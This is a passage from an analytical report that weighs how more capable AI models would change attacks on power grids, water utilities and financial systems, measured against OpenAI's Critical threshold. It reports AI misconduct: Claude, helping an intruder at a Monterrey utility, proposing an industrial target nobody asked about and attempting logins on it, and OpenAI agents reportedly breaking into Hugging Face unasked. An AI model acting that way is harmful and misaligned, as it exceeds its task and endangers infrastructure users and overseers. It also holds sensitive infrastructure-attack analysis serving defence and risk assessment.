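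That risk can severely affect a large operation. In an invented example, an attacker has a 70 per cent chance of staying hidden at each company, and one discovery alerts all the others. The chance of staying hidden everywhere is 34 per cent for three companies but less than 0.1 per cent for twenty. If a model raised the chance at each company to 95 per cent, the chance for twenty would rise to 36 per cent. Real companies don't always warn each other so promptly, and an attacker may not need all twenty. Still, small gains in stealth and reliability could matter much more for a regional attack than for a local one.

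**Knowing the state of the grid.** Supply and demand on a grid have to match from moment to moment, so operators keep spare generating capacity, known as a reserve margin, to cover the sudden loss of a power station. An attack on many sites may therefore have no effect on customers. CERT Polska reports that Poland's national system would have remained stable even if all 30 of the wind and solar farms attacked there had stopped generating.

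That finding applies to the conditions at the time. A grid with 2,000 megawatts in reserve can lose 1,000 without cutting anyone off. If cold weather and repairs have reduced the reserve to 700 megawatts, the same loss may force the operator to disconnect some customers to protect the rest. A failure can also cascade when the loss of one line overloads others. In August 2003, a cascade blacked out about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, some of them for up to four days. Nobody had attacked the grid, but a software fault had kept operators from noticing the first failures. The main obstacle to causing a cascade deliberately is getting current information about the whole network, which no single plant or substation holds.

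An attacker who wants to cause damage that takes weeks to repair generally has to defeat the grid's protective devices, which automatically disconnect lines and machines before a fault can destroy them. These devices turn a dangerous event into an outage, which engineers can usually reverse. If Dragos is right about the 2016 attack, a team with considerable knowledge of grids tried to defeat them and failed. Better programming might remove some causes of failure, but the attacker would still have to predict how real equipment would respond.

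**Hindering restoration.** In Ukraine in 2015, crews could work around the disabled control systems by operating equipment by hand. A utility with fewer field staff, or with equipment that depends more on automation, would recover more slowly. SANS and E-ISAC say the attackers' methods were not specific to Ukraine, but the impact might differ in other countries.

After a complete blackout, operators follow a restart plan, beginning with power stations that can start without outside electricity and then reconnecting the network in sections. SANS and E-ISAC advise utilities to prepare a similar plan for rebuilding their computers from clean copies, and to arrange spare parts and help from other companies. These measures limit the effect of an attack that only wipes computers. They work less well if backups are missing, communications have failed, or many companies need the same spares and specialists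 at once. Damage to large equipment is harder to recover from because manufacturers may have to build replacements to order. War or severe weather can also keep repair crews away. Attackers can interfere with a grid's computers using software alone, but preventing repairs for weeks depends largely on physical obstacles.

### What specialists dispute

The main disagreement is about whether better methods of finding software flaws would make a serious grid attack much more likely. Aaron Larson's *Project Glasswing* (Power Magazine, 2026) argues that the danger is immediate. The article responds to an Anthropic project in which large technology companies use AI to find and repair software flaws. It notes that utilities run old software, may need months or years to install a patch, and are connecting more equipment to networks. It warns that an AI-assisted attack could damage equipment before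 operators notice the intrusion.

Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack*, written by someone who used to work with protection systems, says that the 2015 attackers needed time, access and an understanding of power systems, but not zero-days. The Polish investigations support this view. CERT Polska found weak login protection and previously known flaws, although deleted records leave some steps unexplained.

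Larson is persuasive about intrusion, since slow patching gives attackers more time to exploit the vulnerabilities a model finds. His evidence for physical damage is much weaker. He cites AI-assisted attackers who went from first access to stealing data in 25 minutes, but stealing data belongs to the first stage of an industrial attack, so the example is weak evidence of how quickly anyone could develop and test a way to disrupt a grid.

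Specialists also differ on how well utilities can defend their control systems. Assante and Lee consider control networks more defensible than office networks, because a well-designed one puts several layers of systems and sensors in an intruder's way. Larson stresses that control systems are old and increasingly exposed. Each view fits part of what happened in Poland. Security software stopped the attack on the large plant, while remotely managed wind and solar sites with nobody on duty were much easier to disrupt. Each of those sites matters little to the grid, but a country may have thousands of them, often with similar equipment. The reassuring finding about 30 sites may not apply to an attack on several hundred.

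A longer-running dispute concerns what a grid attack can achieve at all. In BuzzFeed News' *The New Handbook For Cyberwar Is Being Written By Russia*, Robert M. Lee described a "huge disconnect" between expectations in Washington and what attackers could do. Lee helped investigate the 2015 attack and knows the evidence well. But he also co-wrote the two-stage model and the SANS and E-ISAC analysis, and co-founded Dragos, so agreement among these sources is not fully independent confirmation.

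Investigators disagree about who attacked Poland. CERT Polska attributes the attack to a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which analysts link to Russia's Federal Security Service (The Hacker News, 2026). The security companies ESET and Dragos attribute it to a different group, with moderate confidence. The answer affects estimates of risk because CERT Polska knew of no earlier destructive attack by the group it names. If CERT Polska is right, more groups are willing to sabotage energy supplies than the public record had suggested.

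### What a more capable model would change

A model can remove an obstacle only if software or knowledge is what the attacker lacks. The requirements for a long regional blackout differ in this respect:

| Requirement | Kind of problem | Would a more capable model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a utility | Mostly software | Largely, where defences are weak or patches are late |
| Understanding a site's controls | Knowledge | Partly, once the attacker has information about the site |
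| Developing and testing an effect | Software and knowledge; physical if testing needs real equipment | Partly |
| Striking many sites together | Software, labour and secrecy | Much of the labour, and perhaps some of the risk of discovery |
| Knowing the state of the grid | Knowledge | Partly, but only with current data |
| Defeating protection equipment | Knowledge and physical | Uncertain |
| Preventing restoration for weeks | Mostly physical | Only the part that involves computers |

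The exploit condition in OpenAI's Critical threshold applies mainly to the first row. The 2015 attackers completed that step without exploits, so a model that finds zero-days would have given them another way in, but not the knowledge to run three control systems. Such a model would help attackers more against a utility that had fixed its ordinary weaknesses.

The need for plant knowledge is a weaker barrier to attackers than it was when Assante and Lee wrote, because a model can quickly read thousands of stolen engineering documents and explain them to someone who has never worked at a utility. It can't supply facts that the documents leave out, such as a change that staff made by hand last week. Simulation might replace some testing on real equipment, but only as far as it matches the target. NLR's *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* describes research at a US national energy laboratory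 on how attackers might use AI to plan and carry out attacks on energy systems. Such studies, like other tests on simulated control systems, are a better guide to these obstacles than exploit results.

Maschmeyer's theory gives another reason to expect partial gains. He argues that speed, intensity and control trade off against each other in covert operations. An attacker who hurries makes more mistakes, and one who seeks a larger effect has to enter more systems and risks exposure. He attributes the shorter preparation in 2022 to learning, but maintains that a group that has learned still faces the same trade-offs at its new level of skill. A capable model could likewise let attackers prepare faster for the same effect, or attempt a larger one in the same time. His theory predates models that can do much of the work themselves, and he doesn't estimate how far the limits could move. Many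 copies of a model working in parallel would ease the shortage of skilled labour in particular.

An AI model would probably help most those attackers who already understand power systems but have too few people to prepare attacks at many sites. A beginner with the same model might break into a poorly defended wind farm or interrupt a small plant, but would still face most of the obstacles to causing a regional blackout. The larger danger to the grid is therefore a state group that can use the model to prepare twenty intrusions with the staff it once needed for three.

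## What an attack on a water system requires

Most water utilities run their own pumps, tanks and pipes, often with no connection to the next town's, so a failure does not spread from one to another as it can on a power grid. To harm many people, an attacker has to hit many utilities, or one that serves a large city. Small utilities are often easy to get into, which makes hitting many of them more realistic. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of which serve fewer than 10,000 people and have little money for security staff.

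### The intrusion in Monterrey

The best-documented use of AI against a water utility took place in a large city, and the attempt to reach the control systems failed. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified intruder broke into a series of Mexican public bodies and stole large amounts of government and personal data. Gambit Security, which recovered much of the intruder's material, counts nine government bodies. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* gives the number as 11, plus the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area. At Gambit's request, Dragos examined the intrusion at the utility and analysed more than 350 files, most of them attack scripts written by AI.

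Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the intruder used Anthropic's Claude to help plan the intrusion and to write, test and run the tools, and used OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data and write up the results in Spanish. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, OpenAI says that it has banned the accounts and that this kind of analysis also has legitimate uses. Gambit found that the intruder broke into several of the victims by hand rather than with AI, as Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports.

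The intruder got into the utility's office network in January. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program for exploring the network and stealing passwords and data, and kept revising it as parts failed. The techniques were all publicly known. Dragos was more impressed by the speed, since Claude did in hours what would normally take days or weeks.

The intruder had asked Claude to gather information about the office network, without mentioning industrial equipment. Within hours, Claude identified a server connecting that network to the utility's control systems as important and recommended it as a target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated login attempts, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Every attempt failed, and the intruder went back to stealing data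 elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems or learned anything about how the plant worked. The intrusion never got past the first stage of the two-stage model of industrial attacks.

Claude's main contribution was to point out a target that the intruder had not been looking for and probably would not have recognised. Dragos considers this important because far more attackers understand office networks than industrial ones. Dragos also concludes that utilities need better monitoring inside their control networks. This is sensible advice, though Dragos sells such monitoring. In this case, a password that nobody could guess was enough to protect the target.

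Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a similar campaign that continued into June 2026 and affected water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The attackers struggled to copy protected files until, in Unit 42's judgement, a model wrote them a workaround. But they were still careless about their own security, and left their chat interface open to the internet, where researchers found it.

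### Attacks that reached the equipment

Other attackers have got further than the Monterrey intruder with much less effort. In November 2023, hackers whom US agencies linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard took over a controller (a small industrial computer) at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. They chose the device because an Israeli company made it, and they left a political message on its screen. Staff switched to manual operation, and customers kept their water.

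In January 2024, a water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, overflowed for more than half an hour after someone remotely tampered with its controls. A group calling itself the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn posted a video of the intrusion. Mandiant has linked the group to Sandworm, the unit behind the Ukrainian blackouts, so even a state group experienced in industrial sabotage may be associated with an attack this crude. In April 2025, hackers opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, Norway, and released water for about four hours. Nobody was hurt, and the river could have carried far more water. The head of Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers.

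The best-known reported cyberattack on a water system may not have been an attack. In February 2021, an operator at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the cursor move on his screen and a treatment setting rise to a dangerous level. He reversed the change at once. Officials announced that a hacker had tried to poison the town, and accounts of the danger to water systems still repeat the story. Two years later, the former city manager said that an employee had probably made a mistake, and the FBI said it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. An assessor should not count Oldsmar when estimating how often attacks happen. The incident is still useful evidence about defences, because the operator would have responded the same way to an attack or a mistake.

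The largest campaign so far began in July 2026. Akoto (2026), in *How hackers attack municipal water systems*, describes attempts on at least 30 municipal systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July. CISA later counted more than 100 targeted systems across the country that month, and eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* reports that at least a dozen states were affected. The attackers found controllers connected directly to the internet and changed their passwords and network addresses, so operators could not monitor or control the equipment. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists loss of pressure and flooding among the effects. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes, and CISA (2026) reports that some utilities had to tell customers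 to boil their water.

The water authority in Clayton County, Georgia, first treated an outage at several pumping stations as an accident. It now suspects that the outage was part of the campaign, according to WSB-TV's *Water supply under attack by cybercriminals* (2026). As in Poland, some attacks may look like ordinary faults and go unrecorded.

Nobody has firmly established who was responsible. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* mentions reports of an Iranian group. WaterISAC's *CISA Updates Iranian-Affiliated PLC Targeting Advisory (AA26-097A)* (2026) notes that US agencies had been warning since April about Iranian-affiliated hackers who target such controllers. The FBI and EPA do not mention AI. The attackers had little need for it, because locking operators out of an exposed device doesn't require a zero-day or any understanding of water treatment.

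### From a changed setting to public harm

Officials found no evidence that the July attacks had made drinking water unsafe, according to *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI. Several safeguards can keep a changed setting from making customers sick. Pumps and other equipment have physical limits that a controller cannot override. Many plants have alarms or automatic cut-offs. Operators notice odd behavior and can run equipment by hand. Stored water gives them time to respond, and staff test water samples. If these safeguards fail, the utility can still warn the public.

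Workers in Braham, Minnesota, noticed that the well supplying the town's water tower was malfunctioning. They isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. The tower usually holds about two days' supply, so nobody lost water. Plymouth, a larger city, found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, disconnected them and switched to manual operation.

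These checks vary from place to place. The FBI and EPA found that the damage depended partly on what the affected controller did and whether staff could take over by hand. A small utility may have one operator for several sites and nobody on duty at night. The checks can also fail together, because an alarm that relies on the same data as the operator's screen gives no independent warning. In a separate campaign against US controllers, the FBI found that attackers had falsified the data on operators' screens, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*.

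Suppose a plant has four independent checks and each fails in one of every ten attacks (these numbers are invented). All four would fail together in one of every 10,000 attacks. If two of them instead relied on the same data and always failed together, all four would fail in one of every 1,000. An assessor should therefore ask which checks would still work if an attacker controlled the computers. Having a worker read a gauge or test a sample by hand is valuable because those checks don't depend on the computers.

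### Is knowledge of the plant still the main barrier?

Attackers can cause a nuisance at a water utility without knowing much about water treatment. Causing lasting damage or making people ill is harder, and many specialists believe attackers haven't done so because they don't know enough about how the plants work.

The security company Kaspersky catalogued about forty attacks on industrial organisations from the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful reached the machinery, and Help Net Security argues that the attackers' understanding of the equipment best explains the outcomes of those few. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder had unremarkable access to the controls but a rare understanding of which changes the refrigeration machines would not survive. The intruder destroyed the cooling system's compressors, and engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system.

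ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli desalination and water treatment plants, is the opposite case. Its author evidently wanted to cause harm, but an error in the code that checks for the right target makes the program delete itself. Darktrace, the security company that published the first analysis in April 2026, thought a working version could do real damage. Dragos' *ZionSiphon* disagrees, because the malware also looks for programs and files that do not exist at such plants, so correcting the first error would not make it work. Dragos believes a language model made up the names, and estimates that a working version would take months of research and probably an intrusion at the intended victim. The company withholds the technical details to avoid helping the author, which makes its analysis harder to check, but invented file names are strong evidence that the author had never seen such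 a plant's computers. CyberScoop presents the disagreement as part of a longer dispute about how much attention defenders should pay to malware of this kind.

Other evidence suggests that AI is weakening the barrier. In August 2026, five US agencies warned of attackers who were using AI-written scripts to study industrial controllers and prepare for later disruption. Water was among the sectors they targeted most. The warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026), says that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write such tools. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a report that found Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies against controllers used by water utilities. Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank,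 told Cybersecurity Dive after Monterrey that attackers no longer need specialist industrial knowledge.

Ben Am's conclusion goes further than the case supports, since the Monterrey intruder never reached the equipment. WaterISAC, the water sector's centre for sharing threat information, makes a more careful assessment in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*. It expects AI to enable more attackers to target control systems, mainly by making common weaknesses easier and faster to exploit.

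Much of the disagreement comes from treating several kinds of knowledge as one:

| What the attacker needs to know | Public evidence that AI supplies it |
|---|---|
| Which computers lead to industrial equipment | Strong: Claude worked this out unprompted in Monterrey |
| How to communicate with a controller | Fairly strong: the five agencies describe AI-written tools, though ZionSiphon's code was faulty |
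| What a change would do at this particular plant | Weak: ZionSiphon's author guessed, and the Monterrey intruder never got that far |
| Which checks would catch the change | None in these cases |

The first two kinds of knowledge are general, and a model can learn them from manuals and other public documents. The last two depend on the site. ZionSiphon's failure does not show that a model couldn't supply this site-specific knowledge, because its author apparently had no information from a real plant. As with a power grid, a model might find it in the utility's own documents, but no public incident shows a model doing this successfully. Exercises on a simulated water plant are a better way to find out whether a model can do this than waiting for an incident.

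The Monterrey evidence is also old by the standards of AI, since the intruder's models were available by February 2026, months before Astra. When Dragos reported on the case in May, it said it had not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face without being asked to, so it is now reasonable to assume that AI can attack ordinary computer systems on its own. But investigators have not yet described a real attack in which AI acted on its own against the equipment in a water plant.

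The need to know how a plant works is probably still the main barrier to an attack that causes serious physical harm, but it is a poor reason to be confident that utilities will be safe from such attacks over the next few years. It has never protected them from simple disruption.

### Many weak targets

A controller that anyone can reach over the internet is not a hardened target, so a model that helped people disrupt hundreds of small utilities could stay below OpenAI's Critical threshold and would probably be rated High. That ability might therefore not trigger the Critical safeguards, although the infrastructure scenario in OpenAI's threat model can cover weak utilities once a model is Critical for another reason.

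How much the gap matters depends on the combined harm from many attacks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers target 100 utilities a year and disrupt 20. AI lets them target 2,000 with the same rate of success, so they disrupt 400. If each utility serves 5,000 people and each disruption costs $1 million, the attacks affect two million people and cost $400 million. Harm on that scale is a serious national problem, but it is hundreds of times too small to count as severe harm in OpenAI's framework. Scattered disruption of small utilities would probably not reach the top tier even if a developer defined that tier by outcome. It belongs in the tier below, with safeguards in place before release.

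Two other scenarios could be much worse. The first is a long disruption or contamination at a utility serving millions of people, where plant knowledge and independent checks matter most. The second is an attack that uses something many utilities share. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims in July had similar network setups provided by outside contractors, which may have let the attackers reuse a successful attack on other customers. Physical separation protects utilities much less when they share a weakness. A threat model for water should include both scenarios, with the number of people each would affect, how long the effects would last, and which checks would have to fail.

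An assessor also can't infer a utility's security from its size. CISA warns that even water organisations with mature security may have undocumented cellular modems, installed by staff or contractors, that routine checks miss. An attacker could use such a modem to reach a pump even if the utility's office network is well defended.

Because some targets are weak, a model acting without authorisation could do harm at a lower level of ability than the Critical threshold describes. In the Monterrey case, Claude proposed an industrial target that nobody had asked about, although it was already working on a break-in for a human intruder and not attacking by itself. A model that left its permitted task and found an exposed controller would not need a zero-day to stop a pump. The utility's defences would do little to prevent this, so the developer would have to rely on keeping the model isolated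 and noticing quickly when it left its task.

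## What an attack on financial networks requires

Water utilities mostly fail one at a time, but banks are more exposed to each other's failures because every payment between two banks changes the records of both, and many of these payments pass through a few common systems. Thieves have used these connections to steal large sums, but no publicly known cyberattack has set off a financial crisis. An assessor therefore has good evidence about theft, some about disruption, and almost none about a financial crisis, which would do the most damage.

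### A few shared systems

A payment between banks in different countries usually starts as a message on SWIFT, a network that banks own jointly. SWIFT carries instructions but no money. The money moves at settlement, when one bank's balance at a central bank or a larger commercial bank falls and another's rises. Large dollar payments often settle on Fedwire, which the US Federal Reserve runs. According to Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), a lawsuit over the theft described below, Fedwire transfers are often instantaneous and final, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York serves about 250 foreign central banks, governments and international institutions.

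Trading is just as concentrated. After a broker buys a bond, a clearing house often steps in between buyer and seller to guarantee the trade, and a settlement bank exchanges the bond for cash. If the buyer or seller can't deliver, its trading partners may be unable to meet their own obligations that day.

An attacker can do three different things to these systems:

- **Theft** moves money to someone with no right to it. The thief needs the payment system to keep working.
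- **Disruption** stops legitimate payments or trades. The attacker only has to break something that many firms rely on.
- **Corruption** changes the records of who owns or owes what. The attacker has to stay hidden until false entries have mixed with true ones.

### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

On 4 February 2016, hackers sent payment orders in the name of Bangladesh's central bank to the New York Fed, where the country kept most of its foreign reserves. US prosecutors have linked the hackers to North Korea. They had broken into the bank's own network, stolen its SWIFT credentials and installed malware that could delete transactions and change records, so the theft also involved some data corruption.

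| Sum | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| $951 million | The thieves tried to transfer it in 35 orders |
| About $850 million | The New York Fed stopped 30 of the orders |
| $20 million | Left the account for Sri Lanka, but a bank there returned it |
| $81 million | Reached the Philippines, where most of it disappeared through casinos |

The thieves had a customer's valid credentials, so they did not need to break into the New York Fed or crack SWIFT's security software. Fortune's *Here's How the Fed Defended Allegations of Stolen Bangladesh Funds* (2016) reports that the Fed said it had no evidence of a breach in its own systems and that SWIFT had fully authenticated the orders. Lincoln Daily News' *Before massive Bangladesh heist, New York Fed feared such cyber attacks* reports that Fed officials had worried about SWIFT before the theft but took some comfort that nobody had ever cracked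 its security software.

Luck and the thieves' carelessness saved most of the money. The Fed at first rejected all 35 orders as badly submitted, a source told Fortune (2016), but paid five when the thieves sent them again. BusinessLIVE (2016) reports that staff looked more closely because the word "Jupiter" in a Philippine bank's address matched the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions. Finextra's *Poor spelling thwarts Bangladesh Bank hackers* attributes the closer look to a suspicious number of orders for private recipients. Both may be true, since a sanctions match would have led staff to check who the recipients were. The Sri Lankan payment failed because the thieves wrote "fandation" for "foundation", and Deutsche Bank, which was routing the money, queried the spelling.

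The thieves timed the orders for after business hours, as the Friday and Saturday weekend began in Bangladesh. Bangladesh Bank could not reach anyone in New York by phone on Saturday or Sunday. It sent stop-payment orders on Monday, once its SWIFT connection was working again, according to Financial Advisor.

In its lawsuit, Bangladesh Bank alleges that accounts in false names had been open at a Philippine bank, RCBC, for nearly a year before the theft. RCBC denies wrongdoing. Radio Free Asia's *Bangladesh Sues Philippine Bank Over $81 Million Cyber Heist* reports that one casino operator later returned just under $10 million.

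A language model would have spelled "foundation" correctly and could probably have prepared the orders properly the first time. Both tasks require far less than Critical ability, but these small improvements might have gained the thieves hundreds of millions of dollars. A model would have helped less with the accounts and accomplices in Manila, which took months to arrange and needed willing participants.

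Even if the theft from Bangladesh Bank had fully succeeded, it would have brought in less than $1 billion. The bank says this was about two-thirds of its average balance in New York and that the effects on the country could have been catastrophic, though the sum would hardly have affected global markets. To steal several billion, thieves would need richer victims, or several at once, and a way to launder the money before anyone froze it.

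Cryptocurrency has made laundering easier. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after compromising a supplier of the software Bybit used to approve transfers. The FBI attributed this theft to North Korea too. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and Bybit borrowed from other firms to replace the stolen funds.

### Disruption by attack and by accident

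In November 2023, criminals attacked the New York brokerage unit of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), the world's largest bank by assets, with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The unit settled US Treasury trades for other firms. After disconnecting its systems, it could not send settlement instructions in the usual way, and Bloomberg reported that a messenger carried the details across Manhattan on a USB stick. The attackers reportedly got in through a known flaw for which a patch had been available for about a month, so, as in Bangladesh, they did not need a zero-day.

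According to Reuters, ICBC's unit temporarily owed $9 billion to BNY Mellon, the bank at the centre of Treasury settlement. The debt was many times the unit's capital, and its Chinese parent put in money to cover it. Some trades had to take other routes, but the Treasury market kept working. The $9 billion should not go into a threat model as a loss, because ICBC repaid it. Still, the outcome depended on a rich parent and on a creditor that knew how much it was owed, and a smaller firm with the same debt might have failed.

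An accident eight months later affected far more companies. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some banks had trouble serving customers. The crash disrupted the London Stock Exchange's news service, though trading continued. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Parametrix, a company that analyses outages for insurers, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

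Those companies had separate networks and often competed, but they had all given one supplier deep access to their computers. An attacker who controlled such a supplier's updates could reach its customers at the same time and do worse than crash their machines. A model that meets the exploit condition for Critical would be more useful here than against power grids or water systems, because a security supplier is likely to be a hardened target. Suppliers can limit the damage by releasing updates to a few customers first, as CrowdStrike has since begun to do.

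### From an intrusion to a financial crisis

Banks can usually make up a day's missed payments the next day. To cause a crisis, an attacker would have to keep a shared system down, or keep breaking back into it, for longer than its users can work around the disruption. A broker that loses its connection can send data by messenger on a USB stick for a short time, but messengers could not replace a clearing house.

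Damaged records could be worse than a long outage, because a backup undoes false entries only if it predates the tampering. Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments a day and keeps its backups for 30 days. An intruder falsifies one payment in 10,000 and stays hidden for 45 days. By then there are 45,000 false entries, every backup contains some of them, and customers may have spent money that was never theirs.

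OpenAI reports that Irregular, an outside evaluator, used the model Astra to find a flaw in a widely used cloud database that lets someone without a login read and change any of its data. An attacker could use such a flaw to alter a bank's records, but would still need to know which entries to change and how to keep them consistent with other banks' books.

Banks routinely compare their records, a process called reconciliation, which is a serious obstacle to falsifying them. The sender, the receiver and the settlement system each keep their own record of a payment, so a false entry in one will soon not match the others. To stay hidden for 45 days, the intruder in the example would probably have to deceive several institutions at once. Reconciliation gives less protection to records that only one institution keeps. Many US banks therefore store a protected copy of customer accounts, separate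 from their ordinary backups, under an industry scheme called Sheltered Harbor.

Finally, the attack has to make customers afraid for their money. A bank lends out or invests most of its deposits, so even a healthy one can run short of cash if enough customers leave together. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day after the bank announced losses on its investments. The run didn't involve a hack, but it shows how little time a bank may have to prove that its records are sound. If one bank couldn't prove this after an attack, customers of other banks with the same supplier might withdraw their money before finding out whether their own bank was affected.

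Authorities have several ways to slow this process. Exchanges can halt trading while firms find out what happened, although a long halt may itself frighten investors who need cash. Banks can return stolen or mistaken payments, but after final settlement they often need the recipient's cooperation. Bangladesh recovered the $20 million from Sri Lanka because a bank there was suspicious enough to send it back.

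Central banks can also lend to an institution that is short of cash. In November 1985, a software fault left the Bank of New York unable to deliver Treasury bonds to buyers, while it still had to pay for the bonds coming in. The New York Fed lent it more than $20 billion overnight, and the problem did not spread. This works because the central bank can see that the borrower owns enough to repay. If an attacker corrupted the borrower's records, the central bank might not be able to tell a temporary cash shortage from a real loss.

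These defences make it unlikely that an attack on one bank would become a crisis, but they would be much weaker against an attack that damaged records at several institutions at once. A capable model could reduce the labour of such an attack by learning many systems in parallel, as it could for a state group preparing intrusions at many power companies. No published incident shows a model altering financial records consistently across institutions, so any estimate of how much it would help is largely a guess.

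### Weaknesses in cryptography

The attacks described so far exploit faulty software, stolen credentials or trust in a supplier. An attacker could also exploit a flaw in the cryptography that banks use to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them. The proof is often a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key should be able to produce. Its security depends on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve in a practical amount of time.

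On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said they had promptly told the US government, and that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Those newer standards are designed to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics.

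The companies did not name the affected algorithms or say how much computing power an attack would need. They are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't tell which financial systems are exposed. Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).

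On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat", but in a joint statement the same day, it and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The two descriptions would be compatible if the attacks are impractical today but likely to improve. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) interprets the companies' statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

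According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. RSA depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a much larger number, which has 617 digits in RSA-2048. But many systems, including bitcoin, use signatures based on elliptic curves, a different kind of mathematics, and it is unclear from the joint statement whether those are affected.

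A weakness can also be real but impractical to exploit. Suppose that breaking a key takes 2¹¹² steps, and that an attacker's computers perform a billion billion steps a second. The attack would take about 160 million years. A new method that is a million times faster would be a remarkable mathematical result, but the attack would still take about 160 years. A further thousandfold improvement would cut that to about two months. This example is invented and doesn't describe the withheld findings, but it shows why a government might see no immediate threat and still want everyone to change systems quickly.

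Replacing a cryptographic algorithm is much harder than installing a patch, because every system that uses it has to change, and the systems at both ends of a connection have to support the same replacement. In 2024, NIST proposed to stop allowing RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms after 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. A bank with old equipment and thousands of partners would struggle to move that quickly.

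Replacement algorithms already exist. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), responded that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the move to new algorithms had begun, unless AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on. The December findings make his point about timing more urgent because they concern algorithms that people still depend on.

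A threat model built around software flaws can miss the danger of forged digital signatures. Someone who could forge a bank's signature might not need to break into the bank to send orders that pass the recipient's authentication checks, as the orders from Bangladesh did. The bank's security staff would have no intrusion to detect, and fully patched software would not help. Other controls, such as payment limits, separate networks and reconciliation, could still stop the payments or reveal the fraud.

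OpenAI's Critical threshold doesn't mention cryptography. A model that found a new way to break a signature scheme would not clearly meet the exploit condition, which concerns zero-day exploits in particular systems. It might meet the attack condition, but only if it also carried out an attack. The threshold should explicitly cover a practical break of widely used cryptography. The two companies already treat this ability as dangerous, since they are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop such attacks.

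AI developers also have to protect the discovery itself. Encrypting a model and limiting who can run it won't help if someone leaks the method, which may be short enough to write down. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings, but they also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. Secrecy is therefore useful mainly because it gives banks and others time to switch.

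### Which attacks fit OpenAI's scenario

The financial scenario in OpenAI's threat model requires a major intrusion into international financial systems and "multibillion-dollar consequences". None of the cases above clearly meets both requirements:

| Case | Major intrusion into international finance? | Multibillion-dollar consequences? |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | Yes, through a central bank's account | No, even if every order had succeeded |
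| Bybit, 2025 | Arguably, through a cryptocurrency exchange | Close, at about $1.5 billion |
| ICBC's US unit, 2023 | Yes, but limited to one firm | Only if a temporary debt counts |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | No, it was an accident | Yes, across many industries |
| Cryptographic weaknesses, 2026 | No known attack | Unknown |

"Consequences" is too vague for a scenario that has to guide safeguards. It could mean money stolen, business lost, or debts that firms repay within days, and the ICBC attack would qualify only under the last meaning. OpenAI should define it as losses after recoveries and repayments.

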